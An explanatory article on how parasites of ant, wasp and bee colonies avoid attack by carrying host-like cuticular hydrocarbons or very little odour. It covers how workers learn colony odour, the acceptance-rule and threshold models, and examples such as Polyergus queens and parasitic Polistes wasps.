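# Chemical mimicry and chemical insignificance: how parasites of insect colonies evade recognition

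## Insect colonies, their parasites and the odour of membership

Chemical mimicry and chemical insignificance are two ways parasites of social insects live inside a colony without its workers treating them as strangers. Ants, termites and many bees and wasps form colonies in which a few individuals reproduce and the rest, the workers, gather food, rear the young and guard the nest. Workers tell nestmates (members of their own colony) from outsiders mainly by smell, most of which comes from a thin waxy coat on the body. A mimic has a coat that resembles its host's, while a chemically insignificant parasite has hardly any coat, or one that lacks the compounds workers use for recognition.

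An insect that gets into a colony gains shelter, the food workers bring in and a defended entrance. The workers will also feed and clean a larva that isn't theirs if they accept it as brood. Colonies are common, crowded and often long-lived, which makes them ideal for parasites of many kinds, according to *The rediscovery of the putative ant social parasite Manica parasitica*.

Parasites have difficulty entering an ant nest because ants attack most insects that come in, including ants of their own species from neighbouring colonies. Lenoir, D'Ettorre and colleagues (2001), in *Chemical Ecology and Social Parasitism in Ants*, compare the colony to a fortress. Akino (2008), in *Chemical strategies to deal with ants*, notes the irony that this strictness makes the nest so safe for a parasite that deceives the workers.

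### The waxy coat

The coat consists largely of cuticular hydrocarbons (CHCs), which are chains of carbon atoms, usually 20 to 40 of them, with only hydrogen attached. Nearly all insects have CHCs, which fall into three main classes. Linear alkanes are straight chains with only single bonds. Methyl-branched alkanes have one or more side groups along the chain, each a single carbon atom with its hydrogens. Alkenes have a double bond between two carbons. One species may carry dozens of different CHCs, and *A Review of Ant Cuticular Hydrocarbons* counted almost 1,000 across 78 species of ant.

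The coat's original function is to keep water in. Straight molecules lie close together, so linear alkanes form a nearly solid film that water crosses slowly. A branch or a double bond disrupts this packing. Sprenger, Gerbes and colleagues (2021), in *Cuticular hydrocarbon profiles differ between ant body parts*, explain that this disruption lowers the melting point far more than extra chain length raises it, and that a branch in the middle of the chain has a greater effect than one near the end. Ants' coats contain large amounts of branched alkanes, even though a coat made only of long linear alkanes should protect best against drying out.

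The likely reason is that branched molecules can encode more information. A linear alkane with 29 carbons has only one form, but a single methyl group can be attached to it at 14 distinguishable positions, and two groups allow many more arrangements. Hefetz (2026), in *Independent Evolution of Linear and Branched Cuticular Hydrocarbons in Ants*, describes the ant's coat as a compromise between this gain in information and the loss in waterproofing. Ants also make the two kinds of alkane by separate chemical pathways. In the carpenter ant *Camponotus fellah*, a drug that blocks one hormone receptor reduced the linear alkanes but not the branched ones, though a second drug reduced both. This separation matters for parasites because it suggests that an insect could make less of the compounds that identify it and still keep the ones that hold in water.

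### From an insect to a profile

Chemists analyse the coat by gas chromatography with mass spectrometry. Sprenger and colleagues used a typical procedure on 17 European ant species. They killed the ants by freezing and soaked them, whole or in parts, in hexane, which dissolves the wax. They then injected two microlitres of the extract into a gas chromatograph, a long, very thin tube that sits in an oven and has helium flowing through it. As the oven warmed from 60 to 320 °C, the compounds travelled down the tube at different speeds and came out one after another. Each then entered the mass spectrometer, which broke the molecules apart and measured the masses of the pieces.

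A compound is identified by the time it takes to come out and the pattern of its fragments. Alkenes can need an extra step. For *The introduction history of invasive garden ants in Europe*, chemists first reacted them with another substance to locate the double bond. The instrument draws each compound as a peak, and the area under it measures the amount. Sprenger and colleagues discarded anything below 0.5% of the total and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. Biologists call the resulting list of compounds and percentages a CHC profile.

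Two profiles are similar when some measure of distance between them is small. A common choice is the Bray–Curtis dissimilarity, which is calculated by adding up the differences in percentage for each compound, ignoring their signs, and dividing by the sum of all the percentages in both profiles. If one insect has three compounds at 50, 30 and 20%, and another has the same three at 40, 30 and 30%, the differences are 10, 0 and 10, the percentages sum to 200, and the dissimilarity is 20/200, or 0.1. The measure ranges from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles with no compound in common.

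This number doesn't reflect the total quantity of compounds on an insect, which matters a good deal for parasites. Because each profile adds up to 100%, a parasite with its host's exact blend at a fifth of the quantity scores as a perfect match. To detect the difference, chemists need the absolute amount, which they can estimate by adding a known quantity of a reference compound to the extract.

The index also treats every compound alike, regardless of which ones ants notice. In the ant *Pheidole pallidula*, *Social Structure and Genetic Distance Mediate Nestmate Recognition and Aggressiveness* found no link between how fiercely workers from two colonies fought and the distance between the colonies' whole profiles. Aggression was associated with distance when only the methyl-branched alkanes were counted. The study had little statistical power, so its failure to find the first link is weaker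 evidence than the link it did find. The measurements also miss some chemical differences. In *Cuticular hydrocarbons in ants and other insects*, a commentary on a review of the field, Drijfhout notes that some branched compounds leave the column at almost the same time, so chemists record them as one, and that hardly anyone distinguishes mirror-image forms of the same molecule. A whole-body wash also averages over differences between body parts. Sprenger and colleagues found nearly twice the share of linear alkanes on the legs as in the whole-body extract. Drijfhout advises following the statistics with behavioural tests, and the best evidence on recognition comes from researchers who did so.

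### What marks a member

Species differ in which compounds they carry, while colonies of the same species mostly differ in the proportions. Members of a colony keep their blend fairly uniform by grooming and feeding one another and by touching the same nest material. A worker compares the blend on each insect it meets with the colony odour it has learned.

Most ants have a hydrocarbon blend too complicated to rebuild from pure chemicals, but that of *Formica japonica*, a common Japanese ant, has only ten compounds: five linear alkanes with odd numbers of carbons from 25 to 33, and five alkenes of the same lengths. Akino and co-workers made a synthetic copy of one colony's blend. Workers from other colonies attacked it, but workers from the colony it copied did not. In this species, the proportions of these ten hydrocarbons are therefore enough for workers to tell a nestmate from a foreigner.

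Lorenzi and d'Ettorre (2020), in *Nestmate Recognition in Social Insects*, conclude that methyl-branched alkanes and alkenes generally matter more for recognition than linear alkanes do. In *Formica exsecta*, however, the linear alkanes do contain information about colony identity. *The Scent of Ant Brood* reports that colonies of this species can be distinguished statistically from the alkenes alone or from everything except the alkenes. Earlier behavioural tests on the same species found that only one group of alkenes makes workers attack a foreigner. The ants seem to ignore the rest of the profile, even though it also differs between colonies.

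A recent experiment tested the role of alkenes by destroying them with ozone, which attacks double bonds and leaves alkanes largely intact. In *Oxidizing pollutants can disrupt nestmate recognition in ants*, Jiang, Bhat and colleagues (2026) kept four nestmates together for four days, removed one, exposed it for two hours to either ordinary air or air with extra ozone, and put it back. At 100 parts per billion, a level that heavily polluted regions often exceed, the treated ants lost alkenes but kept their alkanes. In five of six species, their nestmates then threatened or bit them. The exception was the clonal raider ant, whose colonies rarely fight one another anyway. In the harvester ant *Messor barbarus*, treated ants still met much less aggression than ants from other colonies did, perhaps because they retained their linear and branched alkanes. Jiang and colleagues could not rule out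 that ozone also changed the ants in other ways.

Linear alkanes tend to matter less for recognition, but there are exceptions. In *Formica japonica*, foreign workers did not attack linear alkanes or alkenes on their own, and reacted only when the two were combined.

### Kinds of social parasite

A social parasite lives off the labour or brood of a social insect colony. Ant specialists often reserve the term for ants that exploit other ants, and call unrelated animals in a nest guests, or myrmecophiles. The wider sense is more useful for comparing disguises, because a beetle and a parasitic queen have to get past the same workers. *The rediscovery of the putative ant social parasite Manica parasitica* puts the number of social parasites in the narrow sense at more than 400 of about 14,000 known ant species, with at least 91 separate origins.

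Slave-making ants steal brood from other colonies. Workers of the European *Polyergus rufescens* raid *Formica* nests and carry the young home, where those that survive to adulthood forage and nurse for their captors. The captives do not replace themselves, so the colony has to keep raiding. A young *Polyergus* queen founds her colony by entering a *Formica* nest, killing its queen and taking over its workers. Lenoir and colleagues use "slave-making" and "dulotic" interchangeably, and other writers prefer "kidnapper ants". *Novel Worker‐Like Behavior Observed in Gynes of the Social Parasite Tetramorium microgyna* calls one species, *Harpagoxenus sublaevis*, the European robber ant.

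Temporary parasites need a host only to start a colony. The queen enters an established colony, replaces its queen and has the resident workers raise her first offspring. As the host workers die, her daughters take over, and eventually no sign of the host species remains. Several *Lasius* ants start colonies this way. In two of these species, the queen seizes and chews host workers before entering the nest, probably to pick up their odour. Temporary parasites make up about half of all socially parasitic ants, according to *Further records of social parasitic ants in Europe*.

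Inquilines live permanently with their host and do not raid. *Tetramorium microgyna*, for example, lives in the nests of *Tetramorium sericeiventre*. *Two new species of socially parasitic Nylanderia ants* gives a total of about 100 inquiline species, most of which produce only males and new queens, with no workers of their own. Killing the host queen would cut off such a parasite's supply of labour, and in many species she survives. *Formicoxenus provancheri*, a small ant, has a looser arrangement. It lives inside nests of *Myrmica incompleta* but keeps its brood apart. Paper wasps have social parasites too. A queen of *Polistes sulcifer* takes over a nest of *Polistes dominula* and leaves its workers to rear her young.

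The guests include crickets, silverfish, the caterpillars of some blue butterflies, and beetles such as *Sternocoelis hispanus*, which lives with the ant *Aphaenogaster senilis*. The caterpillar of *Maculinea rebeli*, one of these butterflies, starts life outside the nest, then workers of the ant *Myrmica schencki* carry it home and rear it. Akino and some taxonomists now place *Maculinea* in the genus *Phengaris*, so the same butterflies appear in the literature under both names. The early chemical work used *Maculinea*.

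### Mimicry and insignificance

Chemical mimicry is a resemblance between a parasite's recognition cues (its label) and its host's. The parasite may make the matching compounds itself, which is biosynthetic mimicry, or take them from the host or the nest, which is acquired mimicry. Many authors call acquired mimicry "camouflage" and use "mimicry" only for compounds the parasite makes. Lenoir and colleagues use "mimicry" for both, partly because one animal can do both. *Maculinea rebeli* caterpillars, for example, produce some of the host's hydrocarbons before any ant has touched them and pick up more inside the nest.

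The term "chemical insignificance" dates from 1999, when Alain Lenoir and co-workers applied it to callows, newly emerged adult ants. Callows of *Manica rubida* carry about 0.15 micrograms of hydrocarbon per milligram of body weight five hours after emerging, against 0.6 at one month, and workers of a foreign colony will often accept an ant that young. In a 2001 review, Lenoir and colleagues used the same idea to explain how parasites enter colonies, especially the young *Polyergus* queen, who arrives at the host nest with almost no hydrocarbons. Lorenzi and d'Ettorre extend the term to any parasite with no cues, with too few for the host to detect, or with only compounds the host does not use for recognition, though not everyone accepts so wide a definition. Going without cues can only work if workers attack strangers for carrying unfamiliar compounds and ignore missing ones. The ozone experiment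 suggests some caution about this, since workers attacked nestmates that had lost part of their label.

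## How a colony tells a member from a stranger

A worker that meets another insect touches it with her antennae, compares its odour with the one she has learned, and ignores it or attacks. This can take a fraction of a second. In *Rapid Decision-Making with Side-Specific Perceptual Discrimination in Ants*, Stroeymeyt, Guerrieri and colleagues (2010) held workers of the carpenter ant *Camponotus aethiops* still and presented them with colony odours. Ten ants did not respond to the odour of nestmates. When the odour came from another colony, six of ten opened their mandibles, the usual first threat, within 120 milliseconds, and the other four did so within 160. Honeybees need about 400 milliseconds to choose between two stimuli, and mice about 200.

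Workers can decide this quickly because the members of the colony already share an odour, which each worker has learned.

### Sharing an odour

Each ant makes its own hydrocarbons, so nestmates could in principle smell quite different from one another. Ross Crozier and Michael Dix described two ways a colony might still recognise its members. In the gestalt model, members exchange hydrocarbons until they all carry roughly the same mixture, the gestalt odour. In the individualistic model, each ant keeps its own label and its nestmates have to know every label.

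Most of the ants studied fit the gestalt model. An ant stores hydrocarbons in its postpharyngeal gland, a sac in the head that opens into the throat. When nestmates lick each other or feed mouth to mouth, they exchange some of these hydrocarbons. Lenoir and colleagues report that researchers tracked radioactively labelled hydrocarbons through colonies of the desert ant *Cataglyphis niger* and confirmed that individuals end up with a common odour. Work on the same species also provided direct evidence that workers recognise nestmates by the hydrocarbons on the body surface and not by the other fatty substances there.

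When researchers housed *Formica selysi* and *Manica rubida* together from a young age in an artificial colony, each species came to carry some of the other's hydrocarbons, and the ants did not fight. They got the foreign compounds from each other's glands rather than making them themselves.

The individualistic model may apply to some ants with small colonies. Workers of *Pachycondyla apicalis* do not feed each other mouth to mouth and seldom groom each other, so they exchange hydrocarbons very inefficiently. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that members of such colonies recognise each other as individuals.

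A young ant takes time to acquire the colony's common odour. In *Cataglyphis niger*, the gland holds about 1.2 micrograms of hydrocarbon when the ant emerges, 4 a day later, 15.8 after a week and up to 28 at maturity. The time an insect takes to develop a full adult profile varies between species. *Nestmate Recognition in Social Insects* gives about 20 days for the ant *Aphaenogaster senilis*, four for the bumblebee *Bombus terrestris* and three for *Polistes* wasps.

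Nestmates share odours through grooming and feeding. This makes them easier to recognise, because they smell more alike and workers can be stricter about what they accept. It also makes the colony vulnerable, because an intruder that joins in picks up the shared odour too.

### Learning the odour

A worker's template, her internal picture of the colony odour, comes largely from learning. Ozaki and Hefetz (2014), in *Neural Mechanisms and Information Processing in Recognition Systems*, compare the newly emerged ant to a clean slate. It carries few cues at first, and over the next few days it acquires the local odour and a matching template. Ants that grow up in mixed-species groups become familiar with the other species, and the more closely a stranger of that species resembles their companions, the less aggressive they are towards it. Slave-making ants rely on this learning, because the brood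 they steal grows up with the captors' odour.

Some learning happens before adulthood. *Larval memory affects adult nest-mate recognition in the ant Aphaenogaster senilis* describes an experiment that exposed larvae to the odour of a foreign colony. As adults, they were less aggressive to ants from that colony than to ants from unfamiliar colonies, and they still tolerated their natal colony. The effect was strongest when the exposure came in the first larval stages. It did not depend on how similar the two colonies smelled, so the larvae had probably learned the foreign odour itself.

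The template also has to change later in life. A colony's odour changes with the seasons and with its membership, so a worker with a fixed template would eventually attack her own sisters. Stroeymeyt and colleagues found that exposure to an odour can alter a worker's response without contact with the ants that produced it. They put glass slides coated with a foreign colony's hydrocarbons into groups of workers for 24 hours, or held coated glass tubes over the antennae of single workers for 18 hours. Both treatments made workers less aggressive towards freshly killed ants from that colony, but not towards ants from other foreign colonies.

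### How long tolerance lasts

These experiments show that ants can learn to tolerate an odour, but not how much contact they need or how soon they forget. Daniel Kronauer's laboratory at Rockefeller University studied both questions in the clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*. This ant reproduces without mating, so daughters are genetically identical to their mother, and researchers can build colonies from the genotypes they choose.

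Bailly, Rossi and colleagues (2026) worked with several such lines in *Tolerance toward foreigners in ants requires chronic exposure for establishment* (*Current Biology*). All the lines had the same hydrocarbons, in different proportions. When the team put single ants into colonies of another genotype, the residents consistently bit or otherwise attacked them. The team then placed young ants, whose own odour was still faint, in colonies of a foreign genotype. Some of the ants carried an inserted marker gene so that the researchers could tell the lines apart in a mixed group.

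After a month, the fostered ants smelled like their foster colony and showed no aggression to its members, according to Rockefeller University's *How ants distinguish friend from foe*. This tolerance was specific to the foster genotype, but the ants also accepted members of their own genotype, even those they had been separated from since the egg stage. The university describes this as an intrinsic sense of self. A simpler explanation might be that an ant never stops making its own hydrocarbons, so it is always exposed to at least some of its own odour.

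Tolerance faded once contact stopped. Aggression resumed after two weeks of isolation according to the paper's abstract, but "within about a week" according to the university's account. The isolated ants' own odour also drifted back towards its original form, and their former foster nestmates eventually attacked them. Occasional contact preserved tolerance for more than a month, but the same schedule of contact could not create tolerance in ants that didn't already have it. Ants were still tolerant after five days of complete separation. Ordinary sensory fatigue wears off in minutes or hours, so the researchers think a longer-lasting memory is involved.

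Workers of this species clearly attack some strangers, so the generally peaceful relations between their colonies may not explain why Jiang and colleagues saw no aggression towards ozone-treated workers.

### One template or several

A worker that tolerates two odours might have one broad template that covers both, or two separate templates. With the broad template, she would also accept intruders whose blend lies between the two odours.

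Neupert, Hornung and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Distinct Chemical Labels of Nestmates in Ants*, studied how workers of the carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus* remember nestmate odours. They divided a colony into groups and added one or two hydrocarbons that were not part of its normal odour. Workers learned the new odour and still accepted ants with the old one. But workers from groups with both added compounds attacked ants that had only one of them. If workers had used a single template broad enough to cover everything from the old odour to the new, they should have accepted those ants too. Neupert and colleagues concluded that workers store several labels separately.

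Field observations also suggest that one worker can know several labels. In tropical American forests, *Camponotus femoratus* and *Crematogaster limata parabiotica* share nests known as ant gardens. Each species keeps its own hydrocarbon profile, so they do not have a common gestalt odour. Yet Lenoir and colleagues report that the ants tolerate members of the other species from their own garden and attack those from other gardens. Each species has apparently learned the odour of the particular colony it lives with.

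Workers within a colony also differ from each other. When weaver ants met the same foreign odour repeatedly, each ant reacted consistently, but some attacked it and others did not. In *Distributed nestmate recognition in ants*, Esponda and Gordon (2015) modelled a colony in which every worker draws her own boundary between nestmate and stranger. No single ant recognises every intruder, but an intruder that gets past one ant may be caught by the next. An experiment in *Ants hold a grudge* suggests that workers differ partly because they can learn the labels of both friends and enemies in brief encounters, and no two workers have the same encounters. A parasite therefore has to get past many workers whose templates differ slightly.

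### Antenna or brain

Workers smell hydrocarbons with sensilla, small hair-like organs on the antennae. The sensilla that detect hydrocarbons are about 20 micrometres long and 4 wide, with many pores in the wall. Most of these hydrocarbons barely evaporate, so the antenna has to come within about one centimetre, according to Ozaki and Hefetz. In *Cuticular hydrocarbon reception by sensory neurons in basiconic sensilla* (2023), Watanabe, Ogata and colleagues report that a single sensillum of the Japanese carpenter ant, *Camponotus japonicus*, contains about 140 nerve cells, which respond to blends of 18 hydrocarbons.

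In 2005, experiments on the same ant by Mamiko Ozaki and co-workers suggested that the antenna itself filters out the colony odour, so that the brain receives a signal only when something foreign is present. Biologists had assumed that the sensory cells signal whatever they detect and that the brain makes the comparison. The team coated glass beads with hydrocarbons from different colonies. Live Science's *Ants Rely on Chemicals to ID Enemies* describes how workers bit the beads with a foreign odour, jumped at them and sprayed them with formic acid. Electrical recordings showed that foreign blends excited the sensilla and nestmate blends generally did not.

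Such a filter could work by desensitisation. An ant is constantly surrounded by its colony's odour, so the cells that respond to that odour may stop reacting, as people stop noticing the smell of their own home. Alternatively, the cells may influence each other. *Putative Neural Network Within an Olfactory Sensory Unit* examined the fine structure of the sensillum and simulated how the nerve cells packed inside it could together distinguish nestmates from strangers.

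Later recordings suggest that any such filter is incomplete. *Chemical Discrimination and Aggressiveness via Cuticular Hydrocarbons in a Supercolony-Forming Ant* tested *Formica yessensis*, whose nests join into huge, largely peaceful networks. The odour of *C. japonicus* activated 95% of the sensilla, and *F. yessensis* workers attacked 95% of the *C. japonicus* they met. But between 28.6 and 45.6% of the sensilla also responded to ants from the same nest or network, and aggression in those encounters was only 0 to 20%. Something beyond the antenna must have stopped these signals from triggering attacks.

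Brain recordings are also evidence against the idea that the antenna completely filters out the colony's odour. Brandstaetter, Rössler and Kleineidam (2011), in *Friends and Foes from an Ant Brain's Point of View*, imaged nerve activity in the antennal lobe, the first part of the brain to receive signals from the antenna. Odours from both nestmates and strangers produced activity there. If the antenna blocked the colony's odour, the lobe should not have responded to nestmates.

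Other evidence places the decision early in the pathway, though not necessarily in the antenna. Stroeymeyt and colleagues found that ants can decide using one side of the nervous system, without passing information between the two halves of the brain. Based on this and the very short reaction times, they proposed that much of the sorting happens in the antennal lobe.

The newest evidence concerns the receptors, the proteins that nerve cells in the antenna use to capture odour molecules. An ant has several hundred types, each probably specialised for one or a few substances. In *Exposure to non-nestmate odors changes the odorant receptor profile in Acromyrmex echinatior*, Bey, Alex and colleagues (2026) tested whether a leaf-cutting ant's experience affects how actively it uses each receptor gene. They divided workers from seven colonies into 42 groups of eight to ten and kept each group for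 three days with a glass slide coated with hydrocarbons from another colony of the same species, hydrocarbons from a related species, or the solvent alone.

On the fourth day, the team measured how long the ants held their mandibles open near the odour. Exposure to the related species' odour lowered the median from 0.5 seconds to zero. Exposure to the other colony's odour lowered the median by the same amount, but the effect varied so much between colonies that the overall difference was not statistically significant.

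The team then examined gene activity in the antennae of ants from two of the colonies. Among ants exposed only to solvent, 52 of 435 receptor genes differed in activity between the colonies. After ants from both colonies had smelled the same foreign odour for three days, only six or seven differed.

This suggests that part of the template may lie in the mix of receptors on the antenna, and a change in that mix could last longer than ordinary desensitisation. The evidence is early, from two colonies and about ten ants per treatment. When the team analysed one of the colonies separately, no single receptor gene changed significantly. The ants might simply have been replacing receptors that the odour had worn out, though Bey and colleagues think the changes they found in other genes point to active adjustment. They suggest that the antenna and the brain both take part, and that learning in the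 brain may adjust the antenna.

The answer affects which parasites a worker can detect. If the antenna removes familiar odours before any signal reaches the brain, a worker can notice an unfamiliar compound but cannot easily notice that a familiar one is missing. If the brain receives the whole odour, the worker could in principle notice either.

### Foreign cues and missing cues

Biologists distinguish two rules for how a worker decides whether to accept an insect. Under an undesirable-present rule, she rejects an insect only if it carries a cue foreign to the colony, or too much of a familiar one. Under a desirable-present rule, she accepts an insect only if it carries the cues that members should have. A worker would therefore accept an insect with no odour under the first rule but reject it under the second.

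The main evidence for the undesirable-present rule comes from Guerrieri, Nehring and colleagues (2009), in *Ants recognize foes and not friends*. They fed workers of the carpenter ant *Camponotus herculeanus* a synthetic hydrocarbon, which then appeared on the ants' surface. This let them test how untreated ants responded to a nestmate with an extra compound, and how treated ants, which had become used to the compound, responded to a nestmate without it.

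Untreated ants attacked ants treated with an extra compound more than the treated ants attacked them, so the aggression was a response to an added compound, not a missing one. Guerrieri and colleagues tested a linear alkane, an alkane with one methyl branch and an alkane with two, and only the alkane with two branches made workers attack. This fits the wider evidence that branched compounds are more informative than linear ones.

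The experiment supports the rule when one compound is missing from a blend of many. It doesn't establish that workers would overlook the loss of most of the compounds, and a parasite with almost no hydrocarbons lacks most of them. Two other experiments suggest that missing compounds can matter. In Neupert and colleagues' experiment, workers attacked ants that had only one of two added hydrocarbons. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, ants attacked nestmates that had lost their alkenes to ozone. However, ozone breaks alkenes into smaller molecules such as aldehydes, so the ants may have reacted to those as foreign cues rather than to the missing alkenes.

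### A worked example

An invented example makes the difference between the rules easier to see. Suppose a colony uses four cues, and a worker's template is (40, 30, 20, 10) in arbitrary units of amount. She meets a stranger with (20, 30, 20, 30), a nearly blank insect with (5, 0, 0, 0) and a good copy with (38, 31, 21, 10). She could apply one of three rules:

- An overall-match rule adds up the differences from the template, ignoring their signs, and rejects if the total is more than 20.
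- An undesirable-present rule rejects if any cue exceeds its template value by more than 5.
- A desirable-present rule accepts only if every cue reaches at least half its template value, which means at least (20, 15, 10, 5).

| Insect | Overall match | Undesirable-present | Desirable-present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger (20, 30, 20, 30) | Differences total 40: reject | Fourth cue is 20 too high: reject | Every cue reaches half: accept |
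| Near-blank (5, 0, 0, 0) | Differences total 95: reject | No cue is too high: accept | Every cue falls short: reject |
| Good copy (38, 31, 21, 10) | Differences total 4: accept | Largest excess is 1: accept | Every cue reaches half: accept |

The good copy passes every rule, so a parasite with a good copy does not depend on which rule its hosts use. The near-blank insect passes only the undesirable-present rule, even though it is further from the template than the stranger. The stranger passes only the desirable-present rule, which in this form ignores excess.

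The near-blank insect's success also depends on whether workers respond to the amounts or the proportions of the cues. If a worker responded to proportions, the insect would smell like (100, 0, 0, 0) to her, because its one cue makes up its whole odour. That cue would exceed the template by 60, and she would attack. The insect can get in only if workers respond to amounts or fail to detect so weak an odour.

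Proportions may also help to reconcile the experiments. Suppose a nestmate loses the second cue completely and has (40, 0, 20, 10) left. A worker who follows the undesirable-present rule and judges amounts would accept her, because no cue is too high. If the worker judges proportions instead, the nestmate has about (57, 0, 29, 14), and the first cue is now 17 above the template. That worker would attack a nestmate that had lost a large part of her label, but would hardly notice the loss of one minor compound and might not detect a nearly blank insect at all. Nobody has shown that ants work this way, but if they do, the same rule could explain both the ozone result and the result from *C. herculeanus*.

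### How little a worker can detect

The amount of odour that workers can detect varies a great deal between the few species tested. *Nestmate Recognition in Social Insects* collects measurements for three species, expressed as fractions of the hydrocarbons on one insect.

| Species | Measurement | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| *Aphaenogaster senilis* (ant) | Smallest amount of whole extract detected | 0.0001 of a worker |
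| *Camponotus aethiops* (ant) | Lowest concentration in a test of telling two concentrations of one hydrocarbon apart | 0.3 of an ant |
| *Polistes dominula* (paper wasp) | Amount of extract on a lure that provokes attack | Two-thirds of a wasp; one-third has no more effect than solvent |

Lorenzi and d'Ettorre infer that paper wasps may have a higher detection threshold than ants, but the three tests measured different abilities. An ant may detect an odour without being able to judge its strength, and the wasps that ignored a third of an extract could well have smelled it but not found it worth attacking.

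For a parasite, the amount of odour that provokes attack matters more than the smallest amount workers can detect. In both *A. senilis* and *P. dominula*, aggression increased with the amount of extract on the lure. A weak odour may therefore reduce attacks on an intruder even when workers can smell it. But if an *A. senilis* worker can detect a ten-thousandth of the extract from one ant, very few parasites can be odourless to her.

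### How different is too different

Nestmates never match the template exactly, so a worker has to tolerate some difference. In the invented colony, a member might have cues of (33, 30, 21, 16) because she is older or has recently eaten something unusual. Her fourth cue is 6 too high, so a worker using the undesirable-present rule with a tolerance of 5 would reject her. A tolerance of 10 would let her in but would also admit a stranger with (32, 30, 20, 18).

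In 1989, the biologist Hudson Kern Reeve published a model of how much difference from the template an animal should tolerate, a limit he called the acceptance threshold. Nestmates usually differ less from the template than strangers do, but the two ranges overlap, so a worker will sometimes admit a stranger or reject a nestmate wherever she sets the threshold. A lower threshold keeps out more strangers but leads to more attacks on nestmates, and a higher one has the opposite effect. Natural selection should favour the threshold at which the two kinds of error together do the least harm.

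A simple version of the model can be written as an equation. Let *p* be the share of encounters that are with strangers, *A* the cost of admitting a stranger and *R* the cost of rejecting a nestmate. Let *s*(*t*) and *n*(*t*) be how common a difference of exactly *t* is among strangers and among nestmates. Raising the threshold slightly at *t* admits a few more strangers, at a cost proportional to *p* × *A* × *s*(*t*). It also spares a few more nestmates, which saves an amount proportional to (1 − *p*) × *R* × *n*(*t*). The best threshold is where the two balance:

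*p* × *A* × *s*(*t*) = (1 − *p*) × *R* × *n*(*t*)

If one encounter in ten is with a stranger, and admitting a stranger does nine times as much harm as rejecting a nestmate, the best threshold is the difference that is equally common among nestmates and strangers. If admitting a stranger becomes twice as harmful, the threshold drops to a difference that is twice as common among nestmates as among strangers. Workers should therefore be stricter when intruders are more frequent or more dangerous. Bey and colleagues note that foragers tend to be more aggressive than the workers that nurse the brood. This fits the model if foragers meet more strangers, though foragers and nurses differ in other ways too.

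A stricter threshold works only against intruders that differ from the template more than nestmates do. In the invented colony, the unusual member differs from the template by a total of 14 and the good copy by 4, so any overall-match threshold strict enough to exclude the copy would also exclude that member.

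## Entering with little or no signature

A newly emerged ant, or callow, can often join a foreign colony whose workers would attack an ant just a week older. The callow carries very little odour of any kind, as do some parasites when they enter a colony.

### Why young ants have little odour

Insects stop making hydrocarbons while they moult. The German cockroach stops two days before its final moult, and a caterpillar loses its whole hydrocarbon coat each time it sheds its skin. An adult ant therefore emerges with a thin coat that it must build up. Lenoir and colleagues report that callows (newly emerged adults) of *Formica selysi* carry 0.12 micrograms of hydrocarbon per milligram of body weight five hours after emerging, 0.22 two days later and 0.6 at one month. Callows of *Manica rubida* rise from 0.15 to 0.3 over the same two days. By then each species already has its characteristic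 profile, but with half the adult amount of hydrocarbons or less.

The blend of hydrocarbons on a *Polistes* wasp also changes during the first three days of its adult life, with branched hydrocarbons increasing relative to linear ones and longer chains relative to shorter ones. A newly emerged wasp therefore has less odour than an older one, and a smaller share of that odour consists of the compounds that matter most for recognition.

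Researchers have moved callows between colonies of ants, wasps and bees, sometimes into colonies of another species, without provoking the adult workers. But workers do notice callows. When experimenters left callows of the ant *Camponotus vagus* in the colony's foraging area, older workers carried them back into the nest. Workers of *Cataglyphis iberica* carry young ants between the colony's separate nests. Workers of both species must somehow be able to tell that these ants are young.

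Lenoir and colleagues therefore mention another possible reason for the tolerance, that callows give off a secretion that attracts adults and stops them attacking. Callows of the slave-making ant *Polyergus rufescens* seem to produce such a secretion, which *Formica* workers take from the callow's anus and find very attractive. In 2001, however, there was no chemical evidence that *Formica* callows produce one. The two explanations are compatible, since an ant could have both a faint colony odour and an attractive secretion.

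The tropical wasp *Synoeca surinama* is an exception, but it fits the idea quite well. Its newly emerged females carry large amounts of short-chain hydrocarbons, which decline over the next few days, and older females approach them aggressively. A single alkene makes up 40% of the young female's blend but only about 5% of a worker's. *The role of juvenile hormone in dominance behavior* suggests that this alkene provokes the aggression. If so, newly emerged females of this species lack the usual protection because they have a strong odour.

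### How parasites could exploit this tolerance

Kleeberg (2016) argues in *The importance of recognition and aggression in the coevolution* that hosts may have to accept parasites with few cues, because workers that attacked every insect with too little odour would also attack their colony's own young. Under a strict desirable-present rule, where workers accept only insects that carry desirable cues, a colony would lose its callows (newly emerged adults) unless workers could recognise them in some other way.

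A weak odour may also benefit ants of non-parasitic species. Some workers of *Ectatomma ruidum* steal food from neighbouring colonies of their own species. These thieves carry reduced amounts of surface compounds, and Lenoir and colleagues suggest that residents mistake them for nestmates because they smell rather like newly emerged adult workers.

Having few hydrocarbons of its own may also help a parasite after it enters the colony. The surface of a callow (a newly emerged adult) readily absorbs odour from nestmates and nest material, and the parasite might acquire the host's odour in the same way.

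Lorenzi and d'Ettorre list 16 parasites, or groups of parasites, and compare their hydrocarbons with those of their hosts. Thirteen carry less hydrocarbon in total than their hosts. The list includes solitary wasps and silverfish as well as parasitic ants, so low hydrocarbon levels have probably evolved many times. But Lorenzi and d'Ettorre chose these examples to illustrate chemical insignificance, so the list can't show how common the trait is among parasites in general.

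### Three forms of insignificance

The young queen of *Polyergus rufescens* is the classic example of a parasite with almost no hydrocarbons. After she establishes herself in a *Formica* nest, she acquires more of them, in a mix that matches her host's. Young queens of two related species, *Polyergus breviceps* and *Polyergus samurai*, carry larger amounts, though still less than their hosts do, and almost all of their hydrocarbons are linear alkanes.

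The host of *P. samurai* is *Formica japonica*, whose workers attacked a foreign blend of linear alkanes and alkenes but ignored either class on its own. A queen with little besides linear alkanes lacks the alkenes needed to provoke these workers, so she might escape attack even if they can smell her.

Other parasites carry a substantial coat of hydrocarbons, but perhaps too little to provoke the host. Before entering a nest of the paper wasp *Polistes biglumis*, a female of the parasitic wasp *Polistes atrimandibularis* carries about 20% as much hydrocarbon as her host. The wasp *Mutilla europaea*, which also exploits *P. biglumis*, carries a similar fraction.

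The best evidence that so small an amount could help comes from a different host, *Polistes dominula*. In the lure experiment reported in *A quantitative threshold for nestmate recognition in a paper social wasp* (Cini, Gioli and Cervo, 2009), foundresses tolerated a third of a foreign wasp's extract. If *P. biglumis* has a similar threshold, a parasite at 20% falls below it. Cini and colleagues took the result as support for chemical insignificance but did not rule out other explanations.

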